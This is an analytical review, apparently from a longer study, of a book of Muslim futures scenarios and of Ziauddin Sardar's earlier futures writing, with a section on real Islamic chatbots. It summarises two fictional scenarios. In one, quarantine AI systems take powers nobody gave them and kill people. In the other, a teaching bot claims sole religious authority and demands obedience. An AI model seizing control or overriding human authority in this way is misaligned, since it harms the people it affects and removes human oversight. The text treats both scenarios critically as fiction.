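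This pair works much like one row of a 2x2 matrix, with the attack held constant and Muslim unity set to low and then high. It fits the authors' favourite verse, that God does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves. But the attack does more damage in "Unattainable Madinah", where it also wrecks the Arabian Peninsula's whole infrastructure and cuts states off from their money and oil, than in "An Inexhaustible Spring", where Muslim states still have resources to pool. The happier outcome may therefore owe as much to wealth as to solidarity, and the authors never explain why people choose to unite in one story and to quarrel in the other.

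In "TransIslam", modernists, traditionalists and feminists realise, without a disaster to prompt them, that their differences are smaller than they had thought and that the *maqasid*, or higher objectives of the Shariah, can accommodate them all. They practise *muhaasabah*, a habit of criticism and self-criticism, and accept "mutually assured diversity", the principle that there are many equally legitimate ways to be Muslim. The scenario is attractive, but it includes no opponents. A preacher who believes that only one way is right would reject the principle, and nobody in the scenario has to deal with such a preacher.

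A smaller scenario, "Muslim Life on Mars", makes better use of disagreement. Colonists argue with their imam about which way to face in prayer, when to fast on a planet without a moon like Earth's, and whether the hajj still requires a trip to Makkah. Malaysian religious authorities had faced a similar question about prayer in 2007, when a Muslim astronaut flew to the International Space Station. They advised facing the Kaaba if possible, and any direction if not.

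### Brain chips, quarantine and a teaching bot

In "Colonisation 3.0", a company called CorteDisk has connected the human brain to the internet. People in Europe and North America download apps, entertainment and education straight into their heads, while Russia and China allow the technology but restrict its content. The company's chief executive wants to help the less fortunate. With support from the US State Department, the company distributes a swallowable chip, the Muse 9, to Muslim countries, starting with the poorest and those at war. Drones provide the Wi-Fi.

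The lessons follow Western disciplines and accounts of history, mostly in English, French and German, and carry assumptions about democracy, property and free markets. Fashion in Kabul and Lagos comes to resemble fashion in London, and many users turn to atheism and denounce tradition. It then emerges that the Chinese sweatshops that made the chips added overrides that slant the same material towards obedience to authority, Maoist revolution and corrupt business, creating a cold war between the two ideologies inside Muslims' minds.

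The chip only does what its makers built it to do, so they cause all the harm in this scenario. The chief executive does so with good intentions, and the people who programmed the overrides do so on purpose. The scenario dramatises the authors' fear that others will colonise the future of Muslims. It also makes Muslims oddly passive, since nobody in it refuses the chip, removes it or writes their own lessons.

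"Algorithms Rule, OK!" starts with a deadly bird flu in Asia and an outbreak of MERS across three other regions. Five powers, including the United States and China, agree to abandon research on automated weapons and build automated quarantine zones instead. The AI systems soon become independent and split up by city. Each isolates people it classifies as a health risk, then deports them or "sterilises" them by burning. National governments fall apart. The systems take control of food, movement and resources, and once a city is free of disease they cut off research into cures. People begin to ask whether the AI could select victims by carbon footprint or ethnicity.

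Meanwhile, refugees head for Sarajevo, one of Europe's last Muslim cities. Untraceable hackers break into Belgrade's system and make it classify Islamic faith as a communicable disease. Security staff take an hour and 27 minutes to find and remove the change, and by then the system has killed 416 asylum seekers.

The hackers are responsible for those deaths, but they only had to change one category because the system was already burning people. The governments that built it without a way to stop it share the blame, and so does the system, which took over powers that nobody had given it. Sardar and colleagues published this scenario shortly before COVID-19. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou abused real quarantine technology by turning bank customers' health codes red, the mark of an infection risk, to stop them from protesting over frozen savings. The scenario includes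 hackers and a runaway machine but leaves out the danger that the officials who run such a system will misuse it.

In "Cyber Islam", a one-paragraph Unthought Futures scenario, developers want to build a bot that can teach Islam at a fairly high level. The bot learns from its students as it teaches them, and eventually absorbs the work of every sect and of Western academics, until it knows more than all scholars past and present. It then claims to be the only judge of true Islam and issues fatwas, or religious rulings, against anyone who disagrees, and nobody can stand against it.

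Here the harm comes from the system itself, since its makers meant well and nobody attacked it. But the harm also depends on Muslims obeying the system, and the authors don't explain why they would. A fatwa is normally an opinion, and a Muslim who doubts one scholar's answer can ask another.

### Chatbots that answer questions about Islam

Muslims now put religious questions to chatbots in large numbers. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023. The assistant searches the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), an encyclopedia of Islamic law and commentaries on the Qur'an. Its makers designed it to answer only from what it finds and to cite its sources so that users can check them, and they wrote its theological policy into its standing instructions.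 "Cyber Islam" mentions the makers only in its first sentence, but the makers of a real chatbot keep deciding how it handles disputed questions, and users may never see those decisions.

Real chatbots have also been much less learned than the fictional one. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to score three systems on prompts from Islamic blogs. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, scored 3.93 for Islamic accuracy and 3.38 for citations. Ansari scored 3.68 and 3.32, and Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, scored 2.76 and 1.82. The paper concluded that none was reliable enough for religious writing. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

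The closest match to the scenario is a less dramatic fault reported in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026). Chatbots seldom invented Islamic content outright, but much more often they left out details needed to look up a hadith or presented a disputed legal opinion too confidently. A chatbot that gives one ruling where scholars disagree can narrow a tradition even without an authoritarian personality. A single "dominant Islam" looks less likely, because several chatbots compete. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most follow Sunni thought, but one, WisQu, is explicitly Shia.

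### How to write an unthought future

To write an unthought scenario, Sardar and colleagues drop an assumption that people take for granted. They examine three such assumptions. One is the belief, which they blame on the Manufactured Normalcy Field, that Islam holds Muslims back and that they must secularise to progress. The authors answer that seventy years of secularising have not solved the problems of Muslim societies. Another is the belief of very pious Muslims that everything would improve if people practised their religion correctly. The authors reply that Muslims have not agreed on what is correct in a thousand years and are unlikely to agree now.

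The last assumption is that there will always be Muslims. Many believers think God has promised to protect Islam until the Day of Judgement. Sardar and colleagues don't dispute that promise, but point out that Islam could exist in theory with nobody practising it. In the resulting scenario, "Islam without Muslims", decades of war and sectarian violence leave the survivors too exhausted and disillusioned to want anything to do with religion. They turn to national cultures and to languages such as Farsi, Urdu and Malay. Muslims in the West, tired of apologising for their faith, call themselves ex-Muslims or assimilate. Islam survives only in history books. This looks very unlikely given how fast the Muslim population is growing, but it makes a believer consider what keeps a religion alive.

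"Ummanity" is almost the reverse. Climate change and population growth lead many young, skilled Muslims to move abroad. Contrary to the common assumption that mass migration must be a crisis, the process is orderly because established Muslim communities organise it, following the example of the people of Madinah who took in the Prophet's followers from Makkah. The newcomers display few religious symbols and earn respect through their work, and eventually most of humanity shares values such as human dignity and care for the environment.

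"Cyber Islam" is harder to classify. An all-knowing machine that demands obedience is a stock figure of science fiction, as in the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, so by the authors' definition the story should be a Familiar Future. In the foreword, IIIT warns readers not to get trapped in futures like that of *The Terminator*. In its defence, the story begins like a Black Jellyfish, with a harmless teaching aid that grows through feedback. It also challenges the book's recurring hope that wider learning makes Muslims more tolerant, because the bot has studied every sect and is less tolerant than any of them. The authors don't develop this uncomfortable idea, and what remains is mostly the familiar tyrant. Serra del Pino treats AI as a familiar image in general and as a deep uncertainty if it becomes conscious, but nothing in "Cyber Islam" suggests that the bot is conscious.

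Serra del Pino argues persuasively that a future can stay unthought even after someone has written it down. A convinced capitalist can describe the end of capitalism, and a believer can debate the non-existence of God, but neither can take the idea seriously with all its implications, because too much else in their worldview depends on it being false.

This reply preserves the idea, but it means that "unthought" describes a reader rather than a scenario. "Islam without Muslims" may be unthought for a devout student in Lahore, while a secular reader in Paris who has long expected religion to fade would find it familiar. A teacher might therefore learn more by asking students which of the 25 scenarios they refuse to take seriously than by relying on the book's sorting.

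## How the study continues and changes Sardar's earlier Muslim futures work

By 2019 Sardar had been writing about Muslim futures for forty years. *The Future of Muslim Civilisation* came out in 1979, with a second edition in 1987, and *Islamic Futures* (Sardar, 1985) is its companion volume. Both books have a much more definite aim than *Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times*. Sardar wanted Muslims to rebuild Islam as a living civilisation with its own science, economics and politics, and to stop imitating the West or their own medieval jurists.

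### Rebuilding a civilisation

Sohail Inayatullah and Gail Boxwell give an admiring account of the 1979 book in *Islam, Postmodernism and Other Futures* (Sardar, Inayatullah and Boxwell, 2003), their selection of Sardar's essays. The 1979 book starts from the idea that Muslims have to reinterpret Islam for every age, following the spirit and values of the Prophet's community in Madinah without copying its details. Sardar thought the Prophet's Companions had set the best standards possible in their conditions, but that a later society could, at least in theory, realise Islamic values more fully. C. F. Beckingham, who reviewed the book for *Futures* in 1980, expected some Muslims to find this "little short of blasphemy". But Sardar's project depends on this idea, because if the best possible society had already existed, Muslims could only copy it.

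Sardar proposed ten Islamic concepts as a guide. They include *ilm* (knowledge), *adl* (social justice) and *istislah* (public interest), as well as *tawhid* and *khilafah*, which the 2019 study also uses. Actions within this framework are *halal*, or praiseworthy, and those outside it are *haram*, or blameworthy. Muslims in each period have to work out what that means in their own circumstances.

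Sardar expected change to take several generations, with setbacks, and to come through *ijtihad*, the reasoned effort to reinterpret Islam's sources. He therefore wrote mainly for scholars and intellectuals. It is less clear how their ideas would reach courts and schools, which governments control.

In a 2010 interview, *The best books on The Future of Islam*, Sardar recalled that most Muslim scholars found his 1979 book difficult, partly because he had to invent a language for the subject. Many asked why they should think about the future when the present had so many problems. He answered with *Islamic Futures*, which took ideas Muslims already debated, such as the Islamic state, Islamic economics and the sharia, and explored the problems each might cause later. The 2019 study opens with the same objection and gives a similar answer, that Islam's basic concepts already concern the future.

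In the 1985 book, Sardar also called for a new economics that borrowed nothing from the West. He argued that Muslim countries could never catch up with the West in material terms and should think of development as social *tazkiya*, or purification and growth. He warned that the microchip would soon end their advantage in cheap labour. The 2019 study makes almost the same prediction about robots. Between the two, Bangladesh used cheap labour to build one of the world's largest clothing industries. The failure of the first warning doesn't prove the second wrong, but Sardar and his co-authors needed to explain what had changed since 1985.

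### From one goal to many futures

The summary of *Islamic Futures* on Ziauddin Sardar's website describes the future as "controllable" and "a truly epochal Islamic resurgence" as something Muslims can plan. By 2019, Sardar and his colleagues thought complexity had made "the conventional notions of control and management" problematic. Their 25 scenarios include revival, but also collapse and the disappearance of Muslims.

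The contrast is easy to overstate, because Sardar had suggested several paths in 1985 and had long argued that the future belonged to many civilisations, each developing in its own way. But in that early work he imagined a revived Islam as one of those civilisations, whereas the 2019 study describes many possible futures for Muslims themselves. This approach is more honest about uncertainty, but it gives readers no standard for judging progress, because Sardar, Serra and Jordan leave them to decide which future they prefer.

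In 1979 Sardar presented Madinah as a society whose values Muslims should try to realise again, perhaps more fully. Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times treats it mainly as a lesson in planning. Before the Battle of Badr, the Prophet went more than a hundred kilometres out of the city, secured a watering hole and rested his troops while the enemy tired. In Madinah he began by establishing a constitution, which the study calls a blueprint for the future community. Its "ultimate futures lesson" is that a society can change radically within a generation, much faster than the rebuilding Sardar once expected. One success is weak evidence for this, and a believer could reply that the Prophet had divine help, which other planners cannot count on.

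In his earlier work, Sardar expects the *ummah*, the worldwide Muslim community, to carry out the rebuilding, and he rejects the nation-state as foreign to Islam. The 2019 study prefers diverse societies, in "networks of communities within communities". But its recommendations still rely on Muslims acting as a single community. It calls for a global Muslim coalition on fusion power, cybersecurity institutions throughout the Muslim world, and Muslim unity on water and energy. These proposals need a degree of cooperation that the study avoids assuming when it describes Muslims.

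The ten concepts of 1979 formed a programme in which Muslims were to test institutions against the concepts and rebuild those that failed. The 2019 study instead offers questions for exploring each of its three tomorrows. Most chapters still end with implications for Muslim societies, which include plenty of advice but no single plan. This suits a textbook, because a student can disagree with half of the implications and still use the method.

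### Islamic science and imported machines

Sardar also wanted an Islamic science. It would still require results that others can test and repeat, but it would change what scientists study and how. They would prioritize poverty and other social needs, look for alternatives to experiments on live animals, and improve traditional techniques instead of discarding them.

His main example was the sophisticated system of medicine that Muslim physicians had developed over 800 years, which he blamed colonial powers for suppressing. He thought its attention to the whole patient and to way of life was still valuable, and called for more research to standardise and improve the system. An error in the same essay shows why the testing matters. As Inayatullah and Boxwell summarise it, Sardar suggested that AIDS had possibly been a mild childhood disease in Africa until it became linked to homosexuality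 abroad and returned in a deadly form. This is false. HIV developed from a chimpanzee virus in Africa, where it was killing people long before doctors identified AIDS in 1981.

The 2019 study treats technology as one force among many, usually developed elsewhere. Sardar and colleagues urge Muslim states to join the mapping of the human brain and to adopt 3-D printed organs early. They also ask whether poorer Muslim countries could afford the organs, whether a printed organ violates the sanctity of the body, and whether misbehaviour in a virtual holy place would be blasphemy. But these questions come after others have decided what to invent, a decision that Sardar in the 1980s wanted Muslims to help make. The later approach is more realistic for a small country with few laboratories, though considerably less ambitious.

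Sardar has also become more pessimistic about information technology. In a 1992 essay he argued that religious scholars had kept printing out of the Muslim world for more than three hundred years to protect their authority. He expected compact discs and expert systems to break the clergy's hold by letting ordinary Muslims search the Qur'an and the scholarship around it for themselves. He overlooked the power of whoever builds the search tool. In the 2019 scenario "Cyber Islam", the technology becomes tyrannical.

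### Who colonises the future

The claim that others will colonise the future of people who don't think about it appears throughout this work, but the colonisers change. Inayatullah, in *Futures of the Ummah*, summarises an earlier article in which Sardar accused futures studies itself of this colonisation. He argued that Western futurists had first served the military and business, then taken up personal and environmental concerns, and were now setting the boundaries of an academic discipline. He also argued that they used non-Western ideas only when these fitted a Western outlook. Sardar later compared the settling of cyberspace to the work of the East India Company. In the 2019 study, the main suspects are technology companies and billionaires.

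This is a useful warning about power, but a government can study the future at length and still rely on foreigners for ideas, chips and software. Western consultants had helped to shape Saudi Arabia's economic thinking before it published Vision 2030, a detailed national plan, in 2016.

### The quarrel over Islamised knowledge

Sardar disagreed with IIIT, the institute that later published the 2019 study, over the Islamisation of knowledge, a programme led by Ismail al-Faruqi, one of the institute's founders. The programme called for Muslim scholars to master modern disciplines such as economics and sociology, rework them from an Islamic standpoint and write textbooks for Muslim universities.

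Sardar set out his objections in *An Early Crescent*, a collection he edited in 1989. He thought the programme treated the disciplines as natural divisions of knowledge, when they are "artificial social constructions" that grew out of Western history. Adding and removing a few values would leave their basic assumptions in place. Islamic economics was the obvious example, because an economist can forbid interest and still assume that people are self-interested buyers and sellers.

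Winkel (1991), in a review also titled *An Early Crescent*, defended al-Faruqi. He argued that the plan was meant to correct the disciplines rather than overthrow them, and that it was for students who needed textbooks. In his view, nobody who had read al-Faruqi's passionate prose could think he simply wanted to wave "an Islamic wand" over Western subjects. Winkel conceded the point about economics but mainly blamed governments, which he said wanted the existing order with an Islamic veneer.

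The defence of al-Faruqi's intentions is fair, but the defence about textbooks is weak. Textbooks teach students which questions belong to a subject, so a textbook that keeps the old questions does more to preserve them than a journal article does. Sardar's alternative also had a practical problem, because a university can't stop teaching economics while scholars invent a replacement.

The quarrel is still visible in a Black Swan chapter of the 2019 study, "The End of Disciplines". Sardar and colleagues describe universities, such as Arizona State University, that are merging or abolishing departments, and see a chance for Muslim societies to reform their own. On page 157 they warn that the old disciplines must not return under "a different (Islamised) name". IIIT thus published a warning against what Sardar had said its own programme would produce. The chapter doesn't mention that programme,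 and elsewhere the study cites al-Faruqi with respect. Sardar and colleagues also speak of the "integration of knowledge", a milder phrase that puts less stress on giving subjects an Islamic label. Oddly for a chapter on the end of disciplines, they also ask Muslims, just before the warning, to build new ones that reflect the worldview of Islam.

### Whose ways of knowing

Inayatullah's *Futures of the Ummah* (1998) mostly reviews computer models of the world's future. He asks what each model leaves out and whose ways of knowing it favours. The most famous, *The Limits to Growth*, which the Club of Rome sponsored in 1972, links population, industry, pollution, food and natural resources. When its makers doubled the world's resources, industry grew and polluted more until food production fell, so the model still ended in collapse. Inayatullah objected that every run used the same variables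 and left out colonialism and inequality. The model also treated population growth as a burden, whereas many Muslims think of children as a resource. Bariloche, a Latin American model, gave priority to basic needs and social justice, and its makers found that meeting those needs was the key to development.

Inayatullah recommends three steps. A researcher studying population, for example, would first forecast it, then ask how different civilisations think about it, and finally question the category itself, perhaps by asking how much damage comes from consumption in rich countries. The 2019 study's population chapter stays close to the first step, though Sardar and colleagues say that young people could boost an economy with the right infrastructure. The Unthought Futures, which involve discarding assumptions, come nearest to the last step.

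Inayatullah also faulted another project, *World 2000*, for promising a dialogue between civilisations while citing few non-Western sources. The same criticism could be made of the 2019 study. Its chapter on what might follow capitalism suggests that "a reformed Islamic economics" could be the answer, but none of the 28 works on its reading list is about Islamic economics, and most are Western books or articles from British newspapers. Readers get a thorough case against capitalism but almost no help in judging the proposed alternative.

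Inayatullah anticipated the study on other points. He expected hackers to fake images of world leaders and robots to gain some legal protection. He differed from Sardar in calling the Islamisation project "crucial", because it could free knowledge from a single worldview. He thought futures studies should keep many possibilities open, but that Muslims would eventually have to choose one and plan for it. The 2019 study gives good reasons to keep possibilities open but little help with choosing one or planning for it.

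### Reviews and later editions

Two reviews, one in Turkish and one in Malay, were favourable. In İLKE's *Postnormal Zamanlarda Müslüman Toplumlar*, the political scientist Ömer Faruk Uğurlu mostly summarises the book. He calls the scenarios speculative, though not as a criticism, and likes invented details such as the brain-chip company CorteDisk because they help readers picture a possible future. He concludes that which future comes about depends on what Muslims do now.

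Abd Rahman (2023), in *Muslim Societies in Pascanormal Times*, praises the book's organisation and recommends it to policy makers, teachers and parents. The review is a poor guide to the contents, since it describes an analysis of citizenship teaching and an extended discussion of love, neither of which is in the book. The two reviews show that the book found sympathetic readers in Turkey and Malaysia, but neither reviewer tests its argument, checks its data or asks whether the three animals and three tomorrows work.

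Scott Jordan prepared an abridged edition in 2022 for IIIT's Books-in-Brief series, which condenses the institute's main publications for readers with little time. The abridged edition keeps the implications and sources for each trend but cuts the explanations heavily, which makes some of the errors more serious. It repeats the implausible summer temperatures for 2100 without explaining them. It also gives the number of Muslim refugees as 65 million, which was roughly the number of people of all religions displaced by war and persecution, including those still in their own countries. The study's main caveat is misprinted as "trends are not density".

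In 2019 Sardar, Serra and Jordan promised to revise the book regularly, because data go out of date and emerging issues can become trends. Sardar and colleagues describe the second edition, from 2025, as thoroughly revised, with new analysis of the COVID-19 pandemic and other recent events.
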